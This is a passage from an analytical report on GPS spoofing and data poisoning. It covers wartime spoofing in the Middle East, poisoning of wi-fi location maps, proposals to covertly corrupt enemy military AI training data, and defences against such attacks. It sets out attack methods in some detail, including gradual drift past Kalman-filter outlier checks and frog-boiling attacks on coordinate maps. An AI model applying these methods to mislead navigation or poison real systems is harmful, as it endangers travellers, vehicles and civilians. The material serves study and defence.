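The best-documented spoofing of recent years is Israel's. In the days after Hamas's October 2023 attack, the Israeli military confirmed that it was disrupting satellite navigation and warned of "various and temporary effects" on location-based apps, according to Haaretz's *Israel Ramps Up GPS Jamming to Thwart Hezbollah, Hamas Drone Attacks*. Residents of the Haifa Bay area said Waze showed them approaching the country's northern border.

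Independent measurements support the admission. Humphreys and Clements, two researchers in Texas, used data from satellites in low Earth orbit to locate the source of false signals that made receivers show their location as Beirut airport (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *GPS disruptions in around Eastern Mediterranean*, 2024). The laboratory later traced at least one transmitter to an airfield in northern Israel (*GPS spoofing affecting civilians in the Middle East*).

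The wrong outputs are just as well documented. Breaking Defense's *GPS shows some Lebanese citizens in Jordan, likely result of combat-related ‘spoofing’* (2024) describes a woman in Beirut whose navigation app showed her in Jordan, 130 miles to the south. Arab News carried accounts from AFP journalists whose phones showed them at Beirut airport when they were in Cyprus, and in Cairo when they were in Jerusalem. The spoofing continued into 2025, when L'Orient Today's *Intense GPS spoofing hits Beirut ahead of Nasrallah’s funeral* quoted a digital-rights group that called one day's interference the most severe since early December.

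GPS spoofing has affected aircraft too. The Los Angeles Times article *Israel's 'GPS spoofing' tricks missiles, but also commercial airplanes, dating apps* (2024) describes a pilot whose terrain alarm sounded as he approached Beirut. He could see the runway, and the instrument landing system, which uses separate radio signals, showed that the plane was in the right place. He told his co-pilot to disregard the alarm and landed with it still sounding. Such an alarm compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can set it off even when the map is correct.

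The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory reports that pilots have become so used to these false alarms that they sometimes switch off the alarm or the GPS. The false signals have had a dangerous and lasting effect on what pilots consider normal, but the aircraft's software has not learned anything from them.

By 2026 spoofing had spread well beyond the places where it began. *Observations of Spoofing* (Lo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that crowdsourced archives of aircraft broadcasts show affected flights near Syria, Israel and Russia, but also elsewhere. At sea, RNTF lists a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships and 22 spoofing hot spots. An older count, relayed by the security company Sophos, found 1,311 civilian ships that had received false positions since February 2016. Spoofed records in the crowdsourced archives could mislead a detector trained on them, but researchers can also use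 the archives to find the spoofing and leave those records out.

Russia's spoofing caused an unusually clear commercial failure. The internet company Yandex's ride-hailing app charged passengers for airport trips they had never made when drivers entered areas with false signals, according to research by the group C4ADS summarised in Axios' *How Russia tampers with GPS* (2019). C4ADS suspected that the transmitters imitated airports because many drones will not fly in airport airspace. Yandex had to redesign the app, which solved the problem. As far as the account shows, the errors recurred because the false signals did, not because the app had learned anything false.

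Argo and colleagues describe false signals sent by accident at a navigation conference in Portland in 2017. Someone failed to shut down a satellite-signal simulator properly, and phones within about ten metres showed the wrong date or time.

### Have spoofed phones corrupted the wi-fi maps?

If war-zone spoofing has caused lasting errors, they are most likely in Apple's and Google's wi-fi maps. Phones in Haifa that accept false satellite signals may report that nearby routers are at Beirut airport. Argo and colleagues note that dense cities can contain up to a million connected devices per square kilometre, so one transmitter could cause many false reports.

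Phones in war zones do contribute data to these maps. Rye and Levin used Apple's database to follow devices moving in and out of Ukraine and Russia, and to study Gaza. They did not look for damage from spoofing, and no one appears to have published a measurement of it, so the corruption that Liu and Papadimitratos warn of is still only suspected.

An experiment on live services has made the suspicion more credible. In *WILD Attack*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) imitated access points at a place where they did not exist and let real phones report them in the normal way. Google's and Apple's services, the Chinese map service A-Map and the volunteer map WiGLE all accepted the false reports. Three phones were enough to create entries for identifiers the services had never recorded, and the entries appeared about as quickly as those for real access points. Rye and Levin say that providers wait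 for corroboration. That practice therefore delayed the false entries but did not keep them out.

The researchers then tested what happens when true and false reports conflict. Google's service replaced the true position with the false one after 11 days of false reporting. Apple's service deleted all the targeted entries within three days. Neither service recovered for at least four weeks after the false reports stopped. This meets the test for poisoning because the error lasted after the attack ended, and it happened on today's largest location services.

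The experiment still differs from the wartime case. Zhu and colleagues falsified the access points while the phones' positions were true, whereas satellite spoofing falsifies the phones' positions while the access points are real. In both cases the provider receives real identifiers with the wrong location. It would have had no reason to doubt the positions in the experiment, but it may be able to reject some of those produced by satellite spoofing. For example, it could easily notice thousands of household routers suddenly reported from one airport runway. Some phones also derive their position partly from mobile masts, as Krebs on Security (2024) mentions, and the mast data might contradict the satellite position before the phone sends a report.

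Wartime spoofing also comes and goes, so accurate reports can arrive between episodes, while Google's entries changed only after 11 days of continued false reports. But that delay means the Israeli military's description of the effects as temporary doesn't rule out lasting ones. The military made the statement within about a week of the attack, before Google's map would have had time to change.

The effect also depends on how far the false position is from the true one. When Zhu and colleagues sent reports of the same access points from two places 183 metres apart, Google's service averaged the positions. When the places were 392 metres apart, it stored one or the other. Spoofing that moves phones to another country would therefore leave an entry either correct or in the wrong country, and the wrong ones are easy to find. Spoofing that shifts phones by a street or two could be averaged into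 the entry, causing a smaller error that is much harder to notice. If Apple's service responded to spoofing as it did in the experiment, its map would lose entries instead of moving them, and users would probably blame the missing positions on poor reception.

Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply. They would need a list of access points in Haifa or Beirut that had certainly not moved. They would then look up the stored positions every week and compare periods of heavy spoofing with quiet ones. The providers could do the same for whole regions from their own records.

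The table sorts the civilian cases by what the published evidence supports.

| Case | Were signals or reports false? | Was the output wrong? | Did a learned error remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's GPS spoofing | Yes, admitted and measured | Yes, for phones and aircraft | Not shown |
| Yandex fares | Yes, according to C4ADS | Yes | Not shown |
| Ships given false positions | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
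| Data-centre freight | Reported for one theft | Yes, for the tracking | Not shown |
| Ghost drivers | Reported | Yes | Not shown |
| Weckert's handcart | No, but the phones were not in cars | Yes | Not shown |
| Wi-fi maps in spoofed areas | Yes, for the satellite signals | Unknown | Suspected |
| Wi-fi maps in the test by Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for at least four weeks |

### The case for attacking an enemy's data

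Armies now have another reason to falsify signals. Some armies use decision-support systems that combine phone, radio, radar, satellite and other data and recommend targets or courses of action. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that this makes corrupting data a possible military strategy.

Their argument starts with how widely such systems are spreading. The United States uses the Maven Smart System for targeting and other tasks, including in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems of their own. The systems tend to work better with more data, so armies want to add commercial and public sources to their own intelligence, but an opponent may be able to plant false data in each new source. AI makes forged images and documents cheap to produce, and the damage may spread further than the attacker intended, harming trade or civilians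 or escalating a crisis.

According to Bresnick and Probasco, the US military almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They use the case to illustrate the risks of combining sources, and don't present it as an attack. It shows how serious the consequences of a wrong output can be, but it is not evidence that anyone had falsified the data.

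*China's Military AI Wish List*, also by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found demand for decision support, better sensors and software to merge data. This is good evidence that there will be more systems to attack, but we can learn less from it about whether anyone is attacking them.

The best public evidence on whether this has happened outside the laboratory is what armies teach. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops learn to feed junk or poisoned data to an opponent's AI, and that their leaders train them to notice when their own systems make mistakes. Chinese writing described in Defense One (2025) recommends skewing what sensors detect and inserting corrupted examples. But much of the same programme consists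 of coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to radar and heat sensors. This is camouflage, which is called evasion in machine learning, and it works without changing any model.

Spoofing also has a long history. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and processed their data by computer to try to find supply convoys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability, but changes how much an army loses when it depends on the system. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for the Israeli institute INSS, takes poisoning more seriously as a separate threat. INSS calls it a major strategic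 vulnerability because its effects may reach users long after a manipulation they never saw.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti recommends that the United States corrupt rivals' training data in peacetime, as covert action approved by the president and reported to Congress. He expects poisoning to cost the attacker little and the defender a lot. He prefers small distortions that build up over time, the same method as the boiling-frog attack.

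Conti proposes gaining access to the laboratory or the dataset rather than transmitting false signals. Ideally this would be done through an engineer working inside the rival's programme, which he concedes is the hardest and riskiest option. He insists that using people in this way is "not hypothetical", but his evidence is that over 90% of the Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. This doesn't show that anyone has been used to corrupt data. If anything it weakens his case, since people who stay in America are not working in Chinese laboratories. He names no operation that has poisoned a military system, and he accepts that corrupted data would make misidentification more likely without guaranteeing it.

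His aims are also in tension. A hidden fault is useful for as long as the enemy trusts the system, but he wants enemy commanders to lose confidence in it and return to slower methods, which requires them to notice that something is wrong. An operation can exploit the enemy's trust first and undermine it later, but it can't do both at once.

### Do these systems learn from the battlefield?

An attacker who can only falsify signals may alter a system's later judgements if the system is retrained on what its sensors collect. Otherwise, the deception affects the system's current picture of the situation and perhaps its stored records.

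Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, the journalist Katrina Manson says in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that Anthropic's language model Claude is reportedly part of the system. Neither source establishes that the system's models retrain on field data. There also appears to be no public information on how often the models change, which feeds supply the new examples, who approves them, or whether the army keeps earlier versions. Even less is known about the Russian, Chinese and Israeli systems.

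A model described as "updating" is not necessarily changing its parameters. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, opens with a sensor network that detects an oddly dispersed group of armoured vehicles. Soldiers gather more data, and the model revises its assessment of what the enemy intends, but its parameters may stay the same. This is closer to a running position estimate than to online learning. Pfaff wants future systems to improve through feedback, but he presents this as a goal for designers, and his example is an illustration, not a report of a real event.

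In the same example, false data could also last in stored reports. The model searches earlier intelligence and operational reports for a precedent for the formation. If an enemy had staged a false pattern months before and it was still in those reports, the model might find it and treat the formation as familiar. The reports would serve the same role as the map of access points does for a phone. This is an inference from the scenario, but it suggests that old false data could mislead Maven in a simpler way, without any retraining.

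Rosen and Anderson-Samways list corrupted training data separately from spoofed sensor data that misleads a system during operations. They note that researchers have observed these failures in experiments and that the same failures could plausibly occur in military use. The public evidence does not go much further than that.

### Secrecy, human review and shared sources

An army that had poisoned an enemy's model would want to keep the method secret, and an army that discovered the damage would not want to publicize its weakness. The absence of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that no attack has happened. But secrecy is not evidence that attacks have happened, and without public cases, the claim that data corruption is becoming a strategy rests mostly on doctrine, procurement and advocacy.

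People also review the system's output before a weapon is used. If a model labels something a tank, an operator can look at the image and disagree. Pfaff points out that this check is not available when the system predicts what an enemy will do, because there is nothing yet to compare the prediction with. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, especially one that matches what they already expected. A slow attack that shifted what counts as normal activity would produce such recommendations. The case of the Chinese ship can be read both ways, since the analysts believed the system but the boarding did not take place.

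Combining sources should make deception harder, because the attacker has to falsify several of them consistently. How much harder depends on whether the sources are independent. Ships' broadcasts, aircraft broadcasts and phone location reports all usually take their position from GNSS, so the same false signals can corrupt all three. *Israel fakes GPS locations to deter attacks* (Michigan Public, 2024) describes planes, people and ships that all appeared to be at Beirut airport for this reason. A system that counted them as separate confirmations would have assigned more confidence to the false location. A radar track or a photograph would have been a better check.

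Attackers, too, have trouble telling whether they have succeeded. Kravchik and colleagues could rerun their detector after every false sample, but an army cannot query the enemy's targeting software. If a drone ignores a convoy, the cause may be poisoned data, cloud, a broken camera or an operator who was looking elsewhere. A commander who sent a second convoy because the first got through would be taking a considerable risk. Jamming is cruder, but its effects are much easier to see, which may be one reason it is so much more common.

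## Can false signals be rejected before the system learns from them?

Input validation means checking each reading before a system uses it or learns from it. A location service can check whether the source is authentic, whether the reading is physically possible and whether independent sensors agree with it. These checks stop crude forgeries but are much weaker against an attacker who works gradually or falsifies several sources together. None of them helps much when a signal is genuine but misleading.

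### Authenticating the source

Galileo's signed navigation messages are the most advanced attempt to authenticate a public positioning signal. Each satellite broadcasts its data with a short code computed from a secret key, and broadcasts the key only later. A receiver stores the data and the code, then uses the key to check that they match. A forger can't read the key until it is too late to use it, as long as the receiver's clock is roughly right.

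The signature proves that the message came from Galileo, but it doesn't cover the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. If an attacker records one satellite's signal and rebroadcasts it a microsecond late, the signature is still valid and the satellite seems to be 300 metres further away. Liu and Papadimitratos also cite attacks that make signals seem to arrive early. Few receivers check signatures, so a location service that accepted only authenticated positions today would lose most of its contributors.

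Phones and mobile networks authenticate each other when they connect, so the mast a phone is connected to is better evidence of its location than the masts it only detects. The exception is when a rogue base station has forced the phone onto an older network. Wi-fi beacons have no such authentication. A phone can verify its owner's router by connecting to it, because both store the password, but a phone passing in the street never connects and so can't make this check. Some companies protect their offices with a list of approved access points, but an attacker can copy any identifier on it.

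A transmitter's physical irregularities, its radio fingerprint, are harder to copy than its identifier, but Liu and Papadimitratos point out that fingerprinting becomes less reliable in rain or heavy network traffic. A fingerprint also proves only that the transmitter is the same one as before. If its owner moves house, the fingerprint still matches but the stored position is wrong. A new router has no earlier fingerprint to match. Because a transmitter's signal changes with temperature and age, the service would also have to keep updating the fingerprints, which would give an attacker another baseline to shift.

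### Testing a reading against physics

A phone can't travel from Haifa to Beirut in a second, so a simple speed limit would catch the sudden jumps that people near the war zones have reported. It is much less useful against a gradual attack. In one of Liu and Papadimitratos's tests, the false position began very close to the true one and moved about 150 metres away in roughly ten minutes, which is about 25 centimetres a second and slower than walking pace.

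Other physical checks examine the signal itself. Genuine satellite signals come from all over the sky, while those of a single transmitter all come from one direction. *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, by Psiaki, O’Hanlon and colleagues, describes a detector that uses two antennas to tell the difference. It can recognise an attack in a fraction of a second, and it detected live spoofing aboard a superyacht. The detector needs precise measurements of the carrier wave, which most smartphones can't monitor, according to Liu and Papadimitratos. MITRE's patent *Wiener-Based Method for Spoofing Detection* (2023) uses the receiver's clock instead. It models the clock's frequency as drifting in small random steps and treats any change that doesn't fit this pattern as suspicious.

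A third check compares a satellite signal's code with the radio wave that carries it. A receiver can use either to track its changing distance from the satellite, and the two measurements stay consistent in a genuine signal but tend to disagree in a spoofed one. EIN Presswire's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release about a paper in the journal *Satellite Navigation*, describes how researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology built this rule into a neural network's training by penalising predictions that violated it.

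The results show that an ordinary learned detector's accuracy may fall to about 50%, no better than chance, on a new kind of attack. The new network was over 98% accurate on familiar scenarios. For ten unfamiliar ones, the release gives a figure of more than 92.7%, which it calls both accuracy and accuracy retention. If it is the share of the original accuracy that remained, the actual accuracy could have been about 91%. Either accuracy is far better than chance, but an attacker needs to find only one method that gets past the network.

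Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States makes the boldest claims, for a portable detector that Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* covered in April 2026. The detector contains no GPS receiver. It directly analyses the radio frequencies it picks up, so it needs no trusted reference and works while moving. Many spoofed signals can be detected because they are stronger than the real ones, but ORNL says its detector can recognise spoofing even when the two are equally strong, and that no other known system can do this. It also says the detector outperformed commercial systems at a Department of Homeland Security test event.

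ORNL gives no rate for missed attacks or false alarms, so we cannot tell how large its detector's advantage was. *A Tool for Furthering GNSS Security Research* (Albright, Powers and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of recorded signals that the same team had earlier created for research on spoofing. Results on recordings like these would make the comparison possible. ORNL designed the detector to warn a truck driver that something is wrong. It would protect a learning system only if the warning were sent with the truck's position reports and the server acted on it.

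### Checking one sensor against another

An attacker who controls a sensor completely can replay its own genuine readings from an earlier time. Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, explain that a detector watching only that sensor can't recognise the replay, because the readings look normal. They therefore compare a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, with its magnetometer, which measures the surrounding magnetic field. When the phone turns, both should change in a related way. Sound can disturb only the gyroscope and a magnet only the magnetometer, so an attacker has to falsify both together. However, a comparison of two sensors has to tolerate at least twice as much noise as a check on one, which leaves more room for small false changes.

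Liu and Papadimitratos, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a detector for phones that doesn't assume any source is trustworthy. A receiver needs at least four satellites to compute a position and usually detects more, so software can calculate many positions from different groups. The detector also calculates positions from access points, mobile masts and the delays of internet messages, in groups of at least three. It smooths each position with data from the phone's motion sensors and gives it a margin of error. The detector raises an alarm if the position the app displays fits poorly with all these positions taken together.

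If an attacker falsifies satellite signals without coordinating them, four genuine signals are enough to reveal the attack, because the position they give will almost certainly conflict with positions calculated from other groups of signals. Coordinated signals are harder to catch because the false positions agree with one another. Liu and Papadimitratos prove that the phone can still recover its true position if the groups containing only genuine signals outnumber the groups that include a false signal and could pass as valid. With 12 satellites, this condition holds when two signals are false (848 genuine groups against 405) but not when three are (382 against 741). If a transmitter imitates every satellite in view, the phone has to rely on its other sources of location data.

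The main test used recordings from 68 drives in the Norwegian village of Bleik during an organised spoofing trial in 2024. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine readings, it caught 80% of the spoofed ones, and at 10% it caught 90%. Even at the 5% setting, a phone that checked its position every second would raise about three false alarms a minute.

On five walking routes in Stockholm, the team falsified satellite and wi-fi signals together so that they agreed. The detector did slightly worse than in Norway, but its detection rate was 41% to 48% higher than an earlier method's, which trusted the wi-fi position. Some banking apps already compare positions from satellites, networks and internet addresses, and the coordinated attack was an attempt to make all three match.

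The comparison with wi-fi has another weakness when it is used to protect a wi-fi map. The detector calculates a position from the locations of access points, which the team took from WiGLE, a volunteer map and one of the services that accepted false entries from Zhu and colleagues. If an attacker has already poisoned the map, a genuine satellite position will conflict with it and may look false. To clean the data, the team asked a language model whether each network's name suggested a fixed place or a mobile hotspot, then looked up the place. This could expose a café's router listed in the wrong town, but an attacker can copy a network's name as easily as its identifier.

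A study at East Texas A&M University tried to detect GPS spoofing from drones' motion data, without using satellite data. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), the university's own account of the study, describes a public dataset of 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing. The researchers trained eight models to classify short stretches of motion data as normal or abnormal, and kept 22 whole flights for testing. The models that did best had already been trained on large collections of other time-series data. One of them, Chronos, used only ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches caught with the share of alerts that were correct.

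That score comes from data in which more than half of the flights were spoofed. Where spoofing is rare, a much larger share of the alerts would be false, even if the detector worked just as well. The method may also suit drones better than phones. A drone steers by its reported position, so a false position changes how it flies, and motion sensors can detect the change. A false position doesn't change how a phone in somebody's pocket moves. The researchers have not yet run the check during a flight.

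*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a detector for cars that tracks how the mismatch between the satellite position and the car's motion develops over time. On one set of driving data, it missed 4.3% of the spoofed samples and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the normal ones. On another, it missed 2.7% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. A rival model missed only 1.7% on the second set but wrongly flagged 6.8%. The KTH detector's error rates were much higher, but it was tested with different vehicles, sensors and attacks, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

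### How one false source takes over

Most self-driving cars combine their sensors into a single position estimate and then judge each new measurement against it. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which tracks both the estimate and its uncertainty. For a position along one line, it works like this:

x ← x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

Here x is the estimate, z is the new measurement, and P and R are their variances, which measure how uncertain each one is. The less certain the estimate is, the further it moves towards the measurement. The filter treats a measurement as an outlier if

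(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.841

which means that it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations away.

Suppose that satellite readings have a standard deviation of 10 cm, that each is followed by one reading from the car's laser scanner (lidar), and that the filter's uncertainty returns to its starting value before the next satellite reading. If the filter and the lidar both have standard deviations of 5 cm, a false satellite reading can differ from the filter's estimate by at most 22 cm without being an outlier. It moves the estimate by 4 cm, and the lidar reading then reverses nearly half of that. However often the attacker repeats this, the estimate never gets more than 10 cm from the truth.

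If the filter's estimate and the lidar are both imprecise, with standard deviations of 30 cm, the attacker can move the estimate much further. A false satellite reading that is 62 cm off now passes and moves the estimate by 56 cm, and the lidar pulls it back by only 5 cm. The second false reading takes the estimate more than a metre from the truth, so the filter discards the next lidar reading as an outlier, even though it is correct. From then on, only the attacker's signal adjusts the position, as happened with the phone monitor.

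Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in a filter from Baidu's Apollo system, which runs self-driving taxis in China. They searched for the most damaging false readings in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive. In 76% of the stretches, even those readings couldn't move the estimate by the 90 cm it takes to leave a local road, so combining sensors provided real protection. In 14% of them, the error exceeded two metres. It grew exponentially in all of these cases, and statistical analysis suggested that the most likely cause was low confidence in the filter and the lidar.

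An attacker can't choose when the filter's estimate will be uncertain, but can wait for that to happen. The attack that Shen and colleagues designed begins with a small false offset and increases it rapidly once the estimated position starts to shift with it. They tested it by replaying sensor data from six drives, not by spoofing a car on the road. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, the attack would have taken the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and onto the wrong side in at least 91%. With settings worked out in advance, the success rates averaged 84% and 81%. The attack is demanding because the attacker has to follow the car and know its exact position throughout.

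This attack is evasion, because it corrupts the car's running estimate of its position and not anything the car has learned. It could become poisoning if the company used the drives to update its maps, since the lidar scans would then be added to the map in the wrong place. Shen and colleagues did not test that.

The obvious remedy is a check independent of the filter. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection, because lane markings show where the car is on the road regardless of the filter's estimate. If engineers added the lane position as another input to the filter, the filter might come to reject it along with the lidar. The problem persists in drones. Han and Kim's *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* (2026), presented at a vehicle-security conference, describes a design flaw in drones' sensor fusion that lets an attacker hijack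 the aircraft and control it precisely.

### Genuine signals that mislead

A reading can also pass every check because it is correct. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid (2025), in *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization*, simulated an illegal transmitter that hides from a network of sensors without falsifying any of their data. The sensors measure signal strength, and a neural network uses their readings to locate the transmitter. The transmitter has several antennas and uses beamforming to send more power in some directions than in others.

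In the simulation, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the transmitter sends four times the usual power towards a sensor 20 metres away, that sensor measures what it would normally measure at 10 metres. By adjusting the power in every direction, the transmitter can produce a set of readings that matches a different location. Each sensor works properly and reports what it measures, so authenticating the sensors would not catch the misleading readings.

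The attack increased the location error by up to five times with 16 antennas and by more than ten times with 128. Adding sensors helped, but even with one in every square metre of the test area, a transmitter with eight antennas could increase the error by up to three times. The transmitter also has to reach its own receiver, and the stronger that link has to be, the less power it has left for deception.

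The conditions favour the attacker, who knows the position of every sensor and has a copy of the neural network. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid simulated one transmitter in a simple radio environment and left out the runs in which their search for a beam pattern failed. The attack is evasion rather than poisoning, because the network doesn't retrain. If a system retrained using its own location estimates as the correct answers, the same genuine readings would poison it.

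A real phone carried as a decoy poses the same problem more cheaply. The phones in Weckert's handcart would have passed authentication, a comparison with their motion sensors, and the proof of proximity used against Sybil devices, because none of these checks can test whether a slow phone on a road is in a slow car.

Tharayil and colleagues mention that some Chinese students who had to walk 10,000 steps a day bought gadgets that add 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour to a phone's count. If such a gadget works by swinging the phone, the motion readings are accurate even though nobody is walking.

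A traffic service could look for groups of phones that move together, but the passengers on a bus in a slow bus lane would look much the same. It could count each group as one vehicle, which would weaken the handcart attack without discarding any reports. The attacker would then have to spread the phones out and find more people to carry them.

### What to do with a doubtful reading

If spoofing is rare, most of the readings a detector flags will be genuine. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is false. At the setting that flags 5% of genuine readings, the KTH detector would catch about 80 of the 100 false readings in every 100,000, but it would also flag 4,995 genuine ones. If the system discarded every flagged reading, 98% of the discarded readings would be genuine.

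An app that has to show a position every second can't work with many false alarms, but a map that receives far more reports than it needs can discard some. It therefore makes sense to apply a stricter limit to learning than to immediate use. The table shows what the KTH detector's rates would mean for a district where 2,500 phones report their positions and a transmitter has spoofed 1,500 of them.

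| Genuine reports wrongly flagged | False reports caught | False reports left | Genuine reports left | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 293 | 950 | 24% |
| 10% | 90% | 156 | 900 | 15% |
| 25% | 94% | 90 | 750 | 11% |

Even an imperfect filter helps a lot here, because it reduces the attacker's share of the data from a level at which the phone monitor's baseline drifted without limit to one at which it would stabilize. The setting that discards a quarter of the genuine reports would be intolerable in a navigation app but may be acceptable for a map that receives many reports.

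The calculation assumes that the check misses false reports at random, which is optimistic. An attack that gets past the check on one phone will probably get past it on most of the others nearby. The check would then remove only genuine reports, and at the strictest setting the attacker's share would rise from 60% to 67%. The check also has to run on honest phones, because a Sybil device can report that it passed.

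A system can still use a doubtful reading that it keeps out of training. A phone can show its best estimate of its position with a warning and withhold the reading from the provider's map. The KTH detector makes such an estimate by excluding the groups it flags as suspicious and averaging the rest. During the Norwegian attacks, its median error was 75 metres, compared with 34 metres for Google's own position, but its average error was lower because it avoided more of the very large errors. That may be accurate enough for someone who is lost, but it is a poor basis for a map. The estimate also depends partly on the access-point locations already stored, so a map that learned from it would tend to reinforce its existing errors.

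Reducing the influence of doubtful readings is a compromise that, unlike discarding them, can let a system recover after an attack. The phone monitor, stuck at a baseline of 220 after the attack, rejected every true count of 100 and never recovered. If it had instead treated any reading outside the threshold as if it lay exactly on it, each true count would have lowered the baseline by 3. After 30 hours the baseline would have reached 130, and the monitor would have accepted the true counts again. Under the same rule, a single absurd reading would also move the baseline by 3, so the attacker could shift the baseline as fast as before without keeping false readings under the threshold. Each of those readings would raise an alarm, however, so the rule is reasonable only if somebody responds to the alarms.

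Discarding doubtful data does more harm in some places than in others. The KTH method works only where there are enough other signals to compare, and a remote road may have a single mast and no access points. Newly installed routers conflict with the stored map because the map is out of date. In an area under attack, jamming may leave ordinary users' phones with too few satellites for a reliable position, so their reports look doubtful too. A service that discards those reports loses genuine data where it needs them to outweigh the false ones. Some attackers would be satisfied with that loss, as they would with Apple's deletion of the entries that Zhu and colleagues targeted.

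## Can anomaly detection tell slow poisoning from ordinary change?

A false reading that passes every physical and cross-sensor check may still be unusual enough to set off an anomaly detector. But as with the phone monitor, each reading the detector accepts helps set the baseline for the next one. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues trace this weakness to the fact that a filter in a changing environment has to accept some new data and use recent history to decide how much change is acceptable. A lower threshold slows an attacker, but it also rejects real change.

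### Frog-boiling on a map of delays

Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked network coordinate systems, which are maps of computers where distance represents delay instead of geography. The file-sharing program Vuze used such a map. Measuring the delay between every pair of computers would take too many messages, so each computer measures the round-trip time to a few others and adjusts its own position. Becker, Seibert and colleagues, in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, give the update rule for Vivaldi, the most widely studied system of this kind:

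xᵢ ← xᵢ + δ(RTTᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖) · u

Here xᵢ is the computer's own position, xⱼ is the position its neighbour reports, RTTᵢⱼ is the measured round-trip time, u is the direction from the neighbour to the computer, and δ sets the step size. If the measured delay is shorter than the map predicts, the computer moves closer to its neighbour.

Suppose a computer at position 0 has a neighbour at 100 and measures a delay of 100 milliseconds, so the map is correct. The neighbour then reports that it is at 110. The measured delay is still 100 milliseconds, so with δ = 0.1 the computer moves to 1. If the neighbour keeps reporting positions further away, the computer keeps moving towards them.

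The main experiment used 200 to 600 computers on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. The attackers joined after two hours, when the map had settled. Without attackers, the median error in the estimated delays was 11%. When attackers made up 5% of the network, the error was 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours, even though a victim had by then contacted each attacking computer only about ten times.

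The 14-hour figure is more reliable than the two-hour one. Elsewhere in the paper, with 11% attackers, the error was only 25% after more than six hours, and with the usual step of 2 milliseconds it didn't begin to rise for four hours. Steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds took effect after two hours. Steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds did less damage by the end, and steps of 250 milliseconds failed. The filter therefore limited the attackers' speed, but not enough to protect the map.

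For comparison, the team ran a crude attack, in which 11% of the computers reported random positions, against a map with no filter. The error after the same time was 23%, and it didn't grow. The filtered map did no better against the gradual attack than the unfiltered map did against the crude one.

These results seem to contradict Kloft and Laskov's limit, under which an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move a baseline by only about a twentieth of the alarm threshold. This is probably because their limit assumes that honest data has a fixed average. On a map of delays, honest computers report the positions they have calculated, which the attack has already shifted, so their reports spread the error instead of correcting it. A wi-fi map could have the same problem if it learned from phones that had used the map to find their own position.

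### Why three different filters failed

The filter in the main experiment used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values v lies from its average m relative to the normal scatter of the data:

D = √((v − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − m))

The matrix C describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. The values included the neighbour's reported error, the measured delay, and the change in the neighbour's position since its last report. An attacker who moves 2 milliseconds at a time shows a change of 2 milliseconds at every step, and the filter never measured the total distance from the starting point.

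Chan-Tin and colleagues also loosened the filter. They set both of its thresholds at 5, although its designers had set one at 1.5, because delays between honest computers on PlanetLab varied too much for the original values. The looser thresholds probably helped the attackers, but tighter ones would have rejected more honest reports and made the map less accurate.

The second defence used a Kalman filter and a group of trusted computers, 8% of the network, that communicated only with one another. The system learned from this group how errors normally develop. Every other computer used that pattern and its own past errors to predict the error of the next report, and rejected the report if the actual error was too far from the prediction. The trusted group protected the filter's settings from attackers, but attackers could still influence the past errors used in each prediction.

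In simulation, the attackers pulled two groups of computers in opposite directions. When 20% of the computers were attackers, a computer was on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of its own. The filter flagged few of the false reports, and the median error didn't change, so an operator watching only the median would not have noticed the attack. The trusted computers' positions remained correct, but the other computers treated the trusted ones as ordinary neighbours, and the defence never used them as fixed points to check whether the rest of the map had moved.

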